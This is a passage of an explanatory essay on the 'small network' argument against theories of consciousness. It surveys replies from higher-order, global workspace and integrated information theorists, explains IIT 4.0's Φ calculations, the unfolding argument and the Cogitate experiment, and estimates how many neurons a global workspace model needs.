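The first criterion alone is not enough, because a very small network can reproduce some of the experiments. In binocular rivalry, a person sees a different picture with each eye, such as a cat and a house, and the conscious image switches between them every few seconds. Hugh Wilson's 2003 model explains this switching with six neurons. Doerig and colleagues regard it as a model of rivalry, not of consciousness.

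They then applied the checklist to 13 theories. The last column below gives the main difficulty they found for each.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | synchronised groups of neurons that bind features into one percept | no contrast between conscious and unconscious processing |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | quantum events in tiny tubes inside cells | no contrast between conscious and unconscious processing |
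| Integrated information | integrated causal structure | unfolding argument, small networks |
| Recurrent processing | feedback between stages of sensory processing | unfolding argument, small networks |
| Global workspace | broadcast to specialised processes | small networks |
| Higher-order thought | a representation of one's own mental state | small networks or other systems |
| Predictive processing | a model that predicts sensory input and corrects its errors | small networks or other systems |
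| Adaptive resonance (Grossberg) | a match between expectation and input | small networks |
| Thalamocortical loop | rhythmic signals between the thalamus and the cortex | other systems |
| NMDA | a particular type of synapse | other systems |
| Attention schema | a model of one's own attention | other systems |
| Sensorimotor (O'Regan and Noë) | how sensations change as one acts | other systems |
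| Self comes to mind | a representation of the body that interacts with percepts | other systems |

Each of the 13 theories has at least one difficulty. Global workspace theory fails the third criterion because two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent core already have the required structure. Even a hierarchy of Grossberg's resonating circuits needs fewer than 100 neurons. Doerig and colleagues don't recommend discarding any of the theories, and they say some of the problems may have simple solutions. They describe the classification as their own reading, since many of the theories exist in several versions.

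### Precise theories and vague ones

The table suggests that theories with a clearly defined process tend to be satisfied by tiny networks, while those that avoid this problem often don't specify which other systems are conscious.

Higher-order theories can face either problem. If a higher-order representation is any second stage of processing that represents the first, then a light sensor with a second unit that switches on whenever the sensor is on would be conscious, and so would any two-stage computer program. If a higher-order thought is instead a thought in the everyday sense, like the one a person has when she notices that she is in pain, the light sensor is excluded, but we have no way to decide whether a bee has such thoughts or what in a computer would count as one.

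Attention schema theory has a similar problem, though Doerig and colleagues think it probably escapes the small network argument as it stands. The theory requires a system to model what attention is, not merely where it is pointing, and that plausibly takes a fair amount of complexity. But the theory lacks a clear account of what counts as modelling attention. If a map of the places getting extra processing is enough, a few neurons could hold one. Otherwise, the theory's defenders have to say what else a system needs before anyone can look for it in an octopus or a program.

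Pointing to the human brain does not solve this. Doerig and colleagues compare the problem to explaining a word processor by describing the operating system and hardware that run it on one computer. The description may be accurate, but we couldn't use it to identify the other, very different machines that can run the same program. In the preprint *Minimal models of consciousness*, Wiese sees a general tension between a model that covers every conscious system and one that describes a particular system completely. He thinks trying to do both at once is almost certain to fail.

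But a precise theory may still require more than a tiny network. The rules of chess are precise, yet nine neurons that are each either on or off can't even record where the pieces are. The adding circuit is also precisely defined, and it needs at least five NAND gates. The trade-off seems to come from existing theories, most of which describe a simple process if they describe one at all. Another theory could describe a process that is both well defined and demanding.

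### A higher-order theory with more conditions

In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, a published reply, Michel and Lau argue that perceptual reality monitoring, a higher-order theory Lau developed, excludes very small networks. The theory requires a mechanism that distinguishes sensory activity the brain generated itself, as in imagination, from activity caused by something outside. The mechanism must also separate meaningful signals from noise and send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A few neurons in a hierarchy cannot do all this. Michel and Lau think David Rosenthal's version of higher-order theory also excludes such networks, because it requires a state that resembles a thought and uses concepts.

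They also say that any system with the right mechanism, including an artificial one, would be conscious in principle. But they suspect that few materials could support that mechanism, because it has to work in real time, and perhaps only something very close to a biological nervous system is fast and efficient enough.

This reply is better than a bare size threshold because it gives the mechanism a function that a tiny network cannot perform. But it rules out small networks mainly through the third job, which involves general belief and rational decision-making. A crude version of the first two jobs might need only a handful of neurons, for example a unit that accepts a signal only when the eyes are open and the signal is strong. Michel and Lau include the third job because the mechanism would otherwise not perform its function. That explains why an agent would benefit from the mechanism,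 but it is less clear why a creature that cannot reason generally should have no experiences. The requirement might also exclude newborn babies and many animals.

Michel and Lau also ask why the 2020 paper treats some rival theories more leniently. Simple artificial agents might achieve the functions in attention schema theory and sensorimotor theory, at least to some degree, so the small network argument should perhaps apply to those theories too. The complaint is fair. Doerig and colleagues admit that a thermostat would be conscious if sensorimotor interaction just meant a loop of information processing, and avoiding that result through a vague definition should not count in a theory's favor.

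Naccache (2020), who has worked on the global neuronal workspace theory since 2001, also replied that his theory can answer the small network argument. The best defense of it, as of higher-order theories, is probably to show that the process it requires is more demanding than a diagram with four or five neurons suggests.

### Adding size, complexity or attention

A theory could keep a simple process and add a condition that excludes small networks. John Taylor, for example, claimed in a commentary on the original argument that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons.

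Doerig and colleagues point out that if two neurons with recurrence are not conscious, but a larger network with recurrence plus some extra ingredient is, the extra ingredient may explain more than the recurrence does. Herzog and colleagues had already suggested that recurrence is "trivially necessary". Many researchers think that a stimulus becomes conscious only several hundred milliseconds after it arrives. A single neuron's membrane loses its charge much faster than that, so something has to sustain the signal, and a recurrent loop can do this. Every conscious brain could therefore have recurrence because it sustains signals, even if recurrence has little to do with why the brain is conscious.

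Albantakis (2025) takes a harsher view in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She argues that adding a minimum size, a complexity threshold or a restriction to biological material is unscientific if it explains nothing further and only avoids an uncomfortable result. She works on integrated information theory, whose supporters accept that result, so this standard favours her side, but I still think it is reasonable.

 

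A size threshold can have a principled basis. Albantakis mentions the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each particle points up or down and affects only its immediate neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most of the particles line up and the material becomes magnetic. In a grid of nine particles, chance fluctuations keep flipping the whole grid, so the alignment does not last. In a grid of billions, a fluctuation that large is so unlikely that the magnet stays magnetic, and the change at the critical temperature is sharp. Someone who thinks that experience appears only above a million neurons needs a similar explanation of why the number matters, because otherwise a million is no better supported than a thousand.

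### Accepting that tiny networks are conscious

Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, instead accepts that even very small recurrent networks have some consciousness. Defenders of integrated information theory agree, since their theory implies that two neurons in a loop are slightly conscious. In this debate, "minimally conscious" means having an extremely simple experience. Clinicians use the term differently, for patients who show slight signs of awareness.

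Albantakis argues that everyone with a complete theory is in a similar position. If a theory states necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, some system will be the simplest one that meets them, and the theory's defenders have to call that system conscious. This seems right, but it leaves open how simple that system will be. The simplest system that meets Lau's conditions might be an animal with a large brain.

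Critics worry that accepting tiny conscious networks leads to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. In this strict sense of the word, the worry is exaggerated, because recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory both imply that a purely feedforward network is not conscious, however large it is. Doerig and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any theory on which most systems are conscious to some degree.

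Their more serious objection is that we have no evidence to test a theory on very small networks. Researchers can compare people who see an image with people who miss it. They can't make such a comparison for a network of two neurons, because nobody knows of any case in which it is conscious or unconscious. We therefore can't use data to decide where to draw the line among small networks, and whoever draws it has to justify it in some other way. Albantakis agrees that we can test theories only on our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. She proposes choosing the theory that best explains human experience in detail and then trusting what it implies elsewhere. We usually treat scientific theories this way, but few of them have to be extended from the 86 billion neurons of a human brain to just two, with no chance of a check in between.

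If tiny networks can be conscious, this also raises the question of how their experience differs from ours. Albantakis thinks global workspace theory cannot answer it, because the theory does not explain how the size or structure of a workspace affects what the experience is like. A theory that allows a five-neuron workspace to be conscious should also explain what the other 86 billion neurons in a human brain add to experience.

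### Theories of human brains only

A defender can also avoid the problem by claiming less. Albantakis describes two readings of global workspace theory that the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes. On the "cautious" reading, global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans. On the "ambitious" reading, specialised processes that compete for access to a workspace, together with global broadcast, would be evidence of consciousness in any system.

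The small network argument doesn't work against the cautious reading, which applies the theory only to healthy adult humans and so implies nothing about a workspace of five neurons. But on this reading the theory also implies nothing about bees, babies or computer programs, and it can't give a minimum number of neurons. In practice people may extend it step by step, first to monkeys and then to mice, because their brains are similar to ours and share an evolutionary origin. Each step is less secure than the last, and this approach helps little with a system that has no common ancestor with us.

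*Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021), another commentary, objects that most of the criteria in the 2020 paper concern whether two systems perform the same function, whereas empirical theories of consciousness are about mechanisms. It argues that the criteria favor some theories over others, and that we should judge a theory by how much its mechanism explains. If so, a toy network that matches a theory's one-line summary might still lack the mechanism the theory is about. For recurrent processing theory, the mechanism could be feedback between areas of visual cortex that helps separate an object from its background, and two neurons exciting each other don't do that.

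This reply is promising but incomplete. Besides feedback, visual cortex has particular cell types, layers, chemicals and patterns of connection. If only some of these features matter, a defender should be able to say which, and then we can ask again how small a network could have them. If they all matter, only brains much like ours could be conscious, and the defender needs a reason to believe that.

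### Whether the intuition is evidence

The argument relies heavily on its second premise, that the tiny networks are not conscious. Most people find this obvious, but it isn't clear how they could have learned it. Albantakis suggests that we link consciousness to intelligence because the two seem to go together in animals. Two neurons are not intelligent, so we assume they feel nothing. If one can occur without the other, intelligence is a poor guide to whether something is conscious.

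The intuition also isn't specific to small systems. In 1714, Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk around in it like a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. An enlarged human brain would give the same impression, even though we know that human brains are conscious. The same reaction to a drawing of seven neurons should therefore count as only weak evidence that the network isn't conscious.

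The intuition still deserves some weight. We rely on judgements about clear cases to decide what a theory of consciousness is a theory of, and someone who thought that thermostats feel warmth would owe us a very good argument. Doerig and colleagues wanted to set aside the hard problem, which is why physical processes come with experience at all, and concentrate on data. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021), another reply to the 2020 paper, argues that this is not feasible, because collecting data about consciousness already means taking a position on it. For example, researchers take a position when they treat a person's report as evidence of experience, or the silence of a seven-neuron network as evidence that it has none.

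The small network argument doesn't need the intuition that tiny networks are unconscious if it concludes only that we have no good evidence that they are conscious. The evidence for these theories comes almost entirely from working brains. Researchers compare a stimulus that a person sees with one she misses, and find recurrent processing, or broadcasting, in the first case and less of it in the second. This shows what makes the difference in a brain where everything else is already in place. Similarly, striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen in the room, which an experimenter who always worked in ordinary air could easily overlook. The 14 stimulated neurons in a mouse's cortex raise the same difficulty, since they had the rest of an awake brain around them.

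On this version of the argument, the right response to a two-neuron loop is to doubt that anyone has shown recurrence to be sufficient for consciousness, rather than to declare the loop unconscious. This is a weaker conclusion than Herzog and colleagues wanted, but defenders of a simple theory still have to explain why the billions of other neurons in every experiment contributed nothing.

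## Does integrated information make consciousness a matter of structure or of size?

According to integrated information theory, the effect of a brain's billions of other neurons depends on how they connect. The right connections can raise Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, far above the tiny value of a two-neuron loop. Otherwise, the extra neurons add nothing, or the system breaks up into many small ones that are each barely conscious.

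### From experience to Φ

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience rather than the brain. Experience exists, and they claim that every possible experience also has five properties, which they call axioms: it exists for the subject who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. Someone who wakes up in her bedroom sees the bed and the white wall in one scene, not in separate experiences of the left and right halves. The scene doesn't include the wall behind her head. She also sees the bed as being in the room, so the parts of her experience are related to each other.

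They then look for a physical counterpart of each property. A physical thing exists, for their purposes, if other things can affect it and it can affect other things. A conscious system must therefore affect itself, and do so as a single whole with definite limits. The calculation takes six steps:

1. Describe the system as a set of units, such as neurons that are either on or off. Write down the probability of every possible next state given every possible present state.
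2. Choose a group of units as a candidate, and hold everything outside it fixed.
3. Find the previous state and the next state that the group's present state picks out most strongly.
4. Cut the connections between parts of the group in every possible way, and find the cut that makes the least difference for the number of connections it could break. The information lost through this weakest cut is the group's own integrated information, written φ (small phi).
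5. Compare the group with every other group that shares units with it. Only the one with the highest φ is conscious. Supporters call it a complex.
6. Look at every set of units inside the complex. A set that has its own irreducible cause and effect there counts as a distinction, and distinctions whose causes or effects overlap form relations. Φ is the total integrated information of all the distinctions and relations.

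Small φ determines which units belong to a conscious system, and Φ measures how conscious that system is. In version 3.0 of the theory, Φ covered only the distinctions that the weakest cut affected, so Φ values from different versions cannot be compared.

The fifth step explains why a brain full of tiny loops would not contain billions of separate consciousnesses. Loops that belong to a larger group with a higher φ are not separately conscious. But this step relies on the axiom of definite limits, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider reasonable but not obvious from introspection. McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, doubts more generally that the physical requirements follow from the axioms.

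### Two units that copy each other

McQueen gives a much simpler calculation, based on version 2.0 of the theory. It illustrates integration, but the result is not the current Φ.

Units A and B are each on (1) or off (0), and at every step each copies the other's last state. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0. The next state must then be A = 0 and B = 1. Two units have four possible joint states, and only one of them remains open, so the pair specifies

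log₂(4) − log₂(1) = 2 bits

about its next state. Now cut the connections. A's next state depended entirely on B, so A's own state tells us nothing about what A will do next, and the same goes for B. Each part specifies 0 bits, and the integrated information is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

In a feedforward pair, B copies A but nothing in the pair affects A. If A is 1, B will be 1 next, and A could be 0 or 1. Two of the four joint states remain possible, so the pair specifies log₂(4) − log₂(2) = 1 bit, and the separate parts again specify none. The simple measure therefore gives the feedforward pair a lower but nonzero score.

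The current measure does give this system a φ of zero, because the cuts now have a direction. One cut removes only what B sends to A, which is nothing, so it makes no difference. The cut that makes the least difference determines φ. For the same reason, a purely feedforward network has a φ of zero even if it has billions of neurons.

McQueen also uses two copying pairs with no connections between them as a simplified model of a split-brain patient, whose surgeon has separated the two halves of the brain. The four units together specify 4 bits, but each pair specifies 2 bits by itself, so the integrated information of the whole is 4 − (2 + 2) = 0. The theory implies that there are now two conscious systems instead of one, although the number of units is the same. Some philosophers dispute that real split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness.

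### Six units wired in different ways

Albantakis and colleagues calculated the current measures of integrated information for several six-unit networks that were in the same state and differed only in their connections.

| Wiring | What forms a complex | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit acts as a bottleneck between the others | one pair, plus four single units | low |
| Three pairs, with weak links between pairs | each pair separately | low |
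| A ring, in which each unit copies the one before it | all six units | 7.65 |
| A lattice of units with varied, overlapping connections | all six units | 6,747 |

The lattice has almost 900 times the Φ of the ring. In the ring, only single units have irreducible causes and effects, so there are few distinctions to relate. The lattice has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations among them. When Albantakis and colleagues changed the lattice slightly, a group of four units had a higher φ than all six together, so the other two dropped out of the complex even though they were still connected to it.

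The number of units still sets an upper limit. A system of *n* units can have at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 distinctions, or 3 for two units, 63 for six and 1,023 for ten. The number of possible relations grows much faster. A large brain with suitable wiring could therefore have a far higher Φ than a tiny one.

Large groups have a disadvantage too, if their units are unreliable. The theory measures how strongly a present state picks out a next state with the formula

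information = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability of that next state given the present one, and *q* is its average probability over all possible present states. Take a ring of *n* units that each copy their neighbour correctly 90% of the time, so that *p* is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> and *q* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The result is about 1.4 for two units and rises to almost 3 for ten. By fifty units it has fallen to about 0.2, because a long, unreliable ring hardly ever reaches exactly the state it picks out. Albantakis and colleagues think the cortex can avoid this problem because its neurons are highly specialised and, in controlled conditions, respond very reliably.

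The amount of firing doesn't determine Φ either. In a network of five units, turning one unit off raised Φ slightly. Disabling the same unit, so that it could never turn on, left a complex of four units with a Φ of 3.31, compared with 10.79 when that unit was on. The theory therefore implies that a silent neuron can contribute to experience as long as it can fire.

### How the theory explains the cerebellum

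The network of three weakly linked pairs suggests why people can lose the cerebellum and remain conscious. Albantakis attributes this to the cerebellum's modular, mainly feedforward anatomy. Cutting the connections between its modules makes little difference, so the cerebellum cannot form one large complex. Much of the back of the cortex looks more like the lattice.

The theory may also account for the large loop from the cortex through the cerebellum and back. Albantakis and colleagues cite preliminary work suggesting that loops that begin and end in a lattice are usually outside its complex, because cutting such a loop loses much less information than cutting the lattice.

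This explanation is plausible, and it uses the same principle the theory applies everywhere else. But nobody has calculated φ for the cerebellum or the cortex, so the explanation extrapolates from six units to tens of billions of neurons. McQueen also points out that, on this explanation, small pockets of the cerebellum should still have some consciousness.

### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a worm

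Six on-off units have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible states, so the first step needs a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 probabilities. Even if each of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* could only be on or off, there would be 2<sup>302</sup> states, or roughly 10<sup>91</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are also about 10<sup>91</sup> groups of neurons to compare, and most of them can be cut in an enormous number of ways. This is why the theory's worked examples typically have between three and six units.

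Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for brains, so a faster computer would not be enough to calculate it. The calculation assumes that the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. At the scales researchers normally use, what a brain does next also depends on its earlier states. For example, a neuron that has just fired is harder to fire again, but a record of which neurons are on now does not show which ones fired just before. The theory also requires searching over every way of dividing the brain into units, from whole regions down to molecules, and over every length of time step. Nobody has worked out how to do this or computed Φ for any real physical system.

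So a figure for a worm or fly circuit cannot be the circuit's Φ. To get one, a researcher would have to treat the neurons as simple switches and analyse a few at a time, or use a substitute measure. Barrett and colleagues call these substitutes proxies, and object when people call them approximations. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path, because physicists can work out how far its answer will differ from Einstein's. A country's GDP is only a proxy for its standard of living, since no formula connects the two. In tests on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some proxies for Φ and lowered others.

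A proxy for integrated information could be useful for comparing a fly awake with the same fly under anaesthetic, but it could not show that a fly has a thousandth of a person's consciousness, or more consciousness than a worm.

The perturbational complexity index is the most successful proxy so far, and its results match the theory's predictions. But Barrett and colleagues say the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too.

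### Grids that would be more conscious than people

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argued in 2014 that some very simple machines would have a higher Φ than any human brain. His example takes a list of *n* numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers. He chose the table so that, however someone divides the list in two, each part of the output depends heavily on the other part of the input. The calculation is routine, and CD and DVD players do something similar to correct errors. If each number can take *p* different values, then

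Φ = (*n*/2) × log₂(*p*)

This is half of all the information the system contains, and it keeps growing with *n*. Aaronson says that with *n* at about 10<sup>14</sup>, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He used an early definition of Φ and had to adjust the example slightly before that definition gave a single answer.

Tononi wrote a 14-page reply, which Aaronson summarises and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that the definition was out of date but accepted the main conclusion. He added that a simpler machine, a large flat grid of XOR gates, would also be conscious. An XOR gate has two inputs and is on when exactly one of them is on.

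A row of the same gates would have almost no consciousness, however long it was. Cutting a row of a million gates in the middle breaks one link, while cutting a square grid of a million gates in half breaks 1,000, because the grid has 1,000 gates on each side. According to Aaronson, Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates in a grid, but stays tiny in a row. Whether size matters therefore depends on the wiring. A grid with a hundred times as many gates would have about ten times the Φ, but even ten billion neurons in a row would have almost none.

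Tononi defended the claim that a grid could be conscious partly by arguing against relying on common sense, since people once thought it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He thinks we should judge a theory by well-established facts, such as that our consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum. He also asked Aaronson to consider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes a vast number of locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far from them. Tononi argued that something physical has to account for these relations, and that a grid has the right structure.

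Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases to know what the word "consciousness" refers to. If a new thermometer read lower in boiling water than in ice, we would replace it. He also accused Tononi of a double standard. If we can't assume that a grid is unconscious, we can't assume that the cerebellum is either, since it might have rich experiences cut off from our own. And the points on a rope are ordered, as they are on a wall, so it isn't clear why Tononi's reasoning doesn't also make a row of gates conscious.

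The charge of a double standard is only partly right. Patients who lose their cerebellum can tell us that they are still conscious. This evidence supports the theory's account of which neurons produce the experiences people report, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about the cerebellum. But it doesn't support the further claim that the cerebellum has hardly any experience of its own. A grid can't report anything, so we would have to accept its consciousness purely because the theory worked elsewhere.

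Pautz (2015) argues in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that the theory has a strange result: a simple grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues try to make this more acceptable by denying that one number can describe how conscious a system is. They suggest tracking, alongside Φ, how complex its experiences are and how much they change over time. A grid of inactive gates could have a very high Φ, but it would experience an empty space in which nothing happened and no time passed.

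That does make the grid seem less like a giant mind. But it means Φ is no longer the full measure of how much consciousness a system has, which it was supposed to be. It also deals only with a grid at rest, whereas Aaronson's original example was a machine carrying out calculations.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object to the idea that wiring matters independently of what a system does. Their argument relies on unfolding a recurrent network into a feedforward one.

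Suppose a recurrent network of ten neurons runs for 100 steps. An engineer could build 100 layers of ten neurons, one layer for each step, and replace every loop with a connection to the next layer. For those 100 steps, the unfolded network would produce the same outputs from the same inputs. It would have 1,000 neurons instead of ten, but according to integrated information theory, it would not be conscious as a whole.

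The argument then goes as follows:

1. Scientists studying consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment that relies on such measurements can distinguish the two.
4. Brain activity cannot settle the matter by itself, because the relation between brain activity and consciousness is what the theories are supposed to explain.

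Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. If the feedforward network's reports count as evidence, they refute the theory, because a network with a φ of zero reports the same experiences as a conscious one. If supporters dismiss the reports because φ is zero, they assume the theory in order to defend it.

Supporters hold that consciousness depends on a system's internal structure rather than its behavior, so they accept that two systems can behave identically and differ in consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three networks that each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each network has three units and goes through the same cycle of eight overall states, but the first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has a Φ of 3.64, and the third does not form a single complex.

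They can add that reports are good evidence only in the right circumstances. Each of us knows that our own brain produces experiences, and we have good reason to think that similar brains do too. A theory that explains those cases well might give us a reason to distrust the same words from a machine with a very different structure. This answers the charge of circularity, because the support for the theory would come from humans, not the machine.

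Another reply is that the argument would count against too many theories. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that a similar substitution threatens most theories of consciousness, provided their predictions about experience can vary independently of a system's reports. For example, an enormous table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs could match a person's behaviour without containing a global workspace. Anyone who denies that the table is conscious is also relying on something other than inputs and outputs.

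These replies show that the theory could be true and could have some evidence in its favour, but they give no way to check whether it is right about an unfolded network. That matters little for humans, since nobody can unfold a brain and we can compare the same person awake and asleep. It matters much more for artificial systems, because systems with different wiring can behave the same way.

### Simulating a brain

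Tononi and Koch write that, according to integrated information theory, digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". A computational functionalist would instead expect a sufficiently faithful simulation to be conscious, because it performs the same computation as the brain.

The difference arises because Φ depends on physical causes and effects. In a simulation, two neurons may excite each other, but the transistors that represent them need not be connected in a corresponding loop. Findlay and colleagues (2024) worked through a small case in which a simple computer simulates a network of logic gates. The computer reproduces everything the network does, but no program gives it the network's causal structure.

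Integrated information theory does not rule out artificial consciousness. Under the theory, a machine might be conscious if its physical connections resembled those of the cortex, but making a computer bigger would not make it conscious.

### The experiment and the dispute of 2025

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, which supporters of both theories had helped design. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people looking at pictures. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Some of these areas kept responding that long, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. Global workspace theory also did badly, because the burst of activity it predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly absent.

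The missing synchronisation counts against integrated information theory's structural claim that connections within the back of the cortex specify what a person experiences. The experiment does not support the view that consciousness depends on the amount of processing, because it did not compare brains with different numbers of neurons. It also did not measure Φ.

The same year, a large group of researchers writing as IIT-Concerned argued that the theory is unscientific, partly because it implies panpsychism. Barrett and colleagues agree that it implies a form of panpsychism. A feedforward network is not conscious as a whole, but on their reading every piece of matter belongs to some conscious system, usually a tiny one with almost no content. They do not think this is a good reason to reject the theory, since rival theories also have implausible consequences.

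They suggest that people who dislike the word "panpsychism" could say "proto-consciousness" for the simplest cases and keep "consciousness" for systems whose causal structure is complex enough. This would bring back a minimum for consciousness, based on structure rather than number of neurons, but they do not say where it should lie.

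## How many neurons would a global workspace need?

Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain, but it is easier to estimate how many neurons a global workspace would need. Researchers can build a simulated network that carries out competition and broadcast, then count its neurons.

One estimate, a few thousand neurons, comes from *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a press release from Queen Mary, University of London, about a review by Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven. According to the release, computer models suggest that a few hundred nerve cells could be enough to count and "only a few thousand could be enough to generate consciousness". If so, a honeybee has more than a hundred times as many neurons as it would need to be conscious.

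### Where the estimate comes from

*Are bigger brains better?* (2009) is a review mainly about behaviour and cognition. Chittka and Niven argue that judging how many items there are, paying attention and sorting things into categories may take very few neurons. They think larger brains contain many copies of the same circuits, which add precision, detail and storage. They cite a network of 12 neurons that can do a simple visual categorisation task, and simulations of basic number skills with a few hundred units.

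In 2019, Vera Vasas and Chittka reduced the number of neurons needed for counting to four. People can take in a small group of objects at a glance, but bees fly up to the objects and inspect them one by one. When Vasas and Chittka gave four connected, simulated neurons the kind of signal a bee would receive on such a flight, the network could count small numbers of items. It needs so few neurons largely because the flight path turns a scene into a series of events, and the network only has to keep track of how many there have been.

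The drop from a few hundred to four is a good reason not to treat the size of any existing model as a minimum. A model shows that a certain number of units is enough for a task, but someone may later find a method that needs fewer. But the four neurons don't include the bee's eyes or the circuits that steer it from one item to the next, so a bee with only these four neurons couldn't count anything.

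The press release doesn't name the model behind its figure for consciousness. The most likely candidate is the model that controls a simulated robot in Shanahan's *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006), but it has almost 40,000 neurons. Another possibility is his later network of neurons that communicate in pulses, described in *A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition*, which shows how a workspace can keep a pattern of activity going while remaining open to new ones. Neither model generated consciousness in any sense that an experiment could confirm. They carried out some of the processing that global workspace theory identifies with consciousness, so the claim that this number of neurons "could be enough" depends on the theory being true and the models leaving out nothing essential.

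### A workspace that controls a robot

Shanahan's robot has two wheels and a camera, and stands among three coloured cylinders. It can see only one at a time. Before the test, a training script taught the network that red is bad, blue is good, and a right turn from the green cylinder leads to the red one. The script also gave the robot a habit of turning right when it saw green. In a typical run, the robot overcomes the habit like this:

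1. The green cylinder comes into view. One motor area recommends turning right and another, more weakly, recommends turning left. A veto stops the robot from moving yet.
2. The image of the green cylinder enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to three areas.
3. Three further areas hold associations between what the robot sees and what it would see after a turn. They compete, and the image of the red cylinder wins and enters the workspace.
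4. The red image activates a group of "punish" neurons, which weaken the recommendation to turn right. Turning left is now the stronger option.
5. The robot rehearses the left turn in the same way. The image of the blue cylinder activates "reward" neurons, the veto lifts, and the robot turns left.

Shanahan checked whether a broadcast had worked by measuring how much the pattern in the workspace revealed about the pattern in each receiving area. A high score meant that the area had settled into a similar pattern. An area with no similar pattern stored went quiet, so the broadcast did not always work in all three areas.

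The camera's resolution seems to account for most of the 40,000 neurons. The camera has 64 × 64 pixels, and each of the two visual buffers has one neuron per pixel, or 4,096. If the workspace and the six areas around it have the same resolution, these nine maps contain 36,864 neurons in total. With a 16 × 16 camera, they would contain 2,304. The robot would see less sharply, but the competition and the broadcast would work in the same way. So the difference between "a few thousand" and 40,000 may have little to do with what a workspace requires.

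The units also differ from biological neurons. Each one stores a table of input patterns and gives the output paired with the closest match, if that match is close enough.

Shanahan puts "conscious" in scare quotes when he applies it to the robot because its surroundings are very simple, its internal activity is limited and its range of behaviour is narrow. But he says the quotation marks might be harder to justify for a humanoid robot that lived in a natural environment and had 100,000 regions in its broadcast system instead of six. This makes the amount of processing relevant to a theory about the kind of computation. He doesn't explain why more regions would matter, and he calls the scenario pure science fiction.

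A later project used fewer neurons. *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer Game Character* (Fountas, Gamez and Fidjeland, 2011) describes modules for following walls and shooting opponents that used fewer than 2,000 neurons. The game supplied directions and distances as numbers, so the network didn't need to recognise anything in an image. Even so, it used 100 neurons to represent a single quantity, such as the speed of one of the character's two virtual motors. The workspace meant to coordinate the modules was only partly finished, so 2,000 isn't the size of a complete system either.

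### The simulations by Dehaene and Changeux

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the version of the theory that locates the workspace in neurons with long-range connections. In 1998, with Michel Kerszberg, they simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in green and has to name the ink colour. *Apophatic science* describes the input as two sets of four units, one for colour words and the other for colours. The network first learned to respond to each set separately. It then had to respond to one set while the other interfered, and it succeeded after a period of errors like that of human subjects.

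The workspace units could strengthen or suppress the specialised ones. They were most active while the network was learning the new task and just after it made a mistake. A vigilance signal and a reward signal helped determine which pattern of workspace activity persisted.

In 1998, Dehaene and his co-authors explicitly denied that they had given "an exhaustive description of a 'conscious workspace'", as Albantakis notes. *Apophatic science* still attributes to Dehaene the view that the model is conscious, based on a later passage in which he calls "conscious" whichever representation wins the competition for the workspace. The passage doesn't seem to support this. It can be read as a claim about which of a person's representations are conscious, without implying that everything with a workspace has experiences. But the denial would be more useful with a list of what the model lacked, because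 anyone estimating the number of neurons needs to know what else to include.

In 2003, Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux simulated the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. They arranged the simulated neurons in a hierarchy of columns, each modelled on a small piece of cortex and the corresponding part of the thalamus. Both targets activated the lower levels. At the higher levels, the neurons for one target inhibited those for the other, so activity from the second target couldn't spread there while the first was still active. In this model, a target reached the workspace when it set off lasting activity at the higher levels, which then fed back to the lower ones.

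Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, used similar columns to study a network already active before any stimulus arrives. Rhythmic activity began at a precise threshold, which depended on signals representing the brain's arousal systems. Within the active network, one of many possible patterns suddenly took over the neurons with long-range connections. While that pattern lasted, it could block an outside stimulus. *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a summary for general readers, compares this to walking into a parking meter while distracted.

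### How a small rise in input causes ignition

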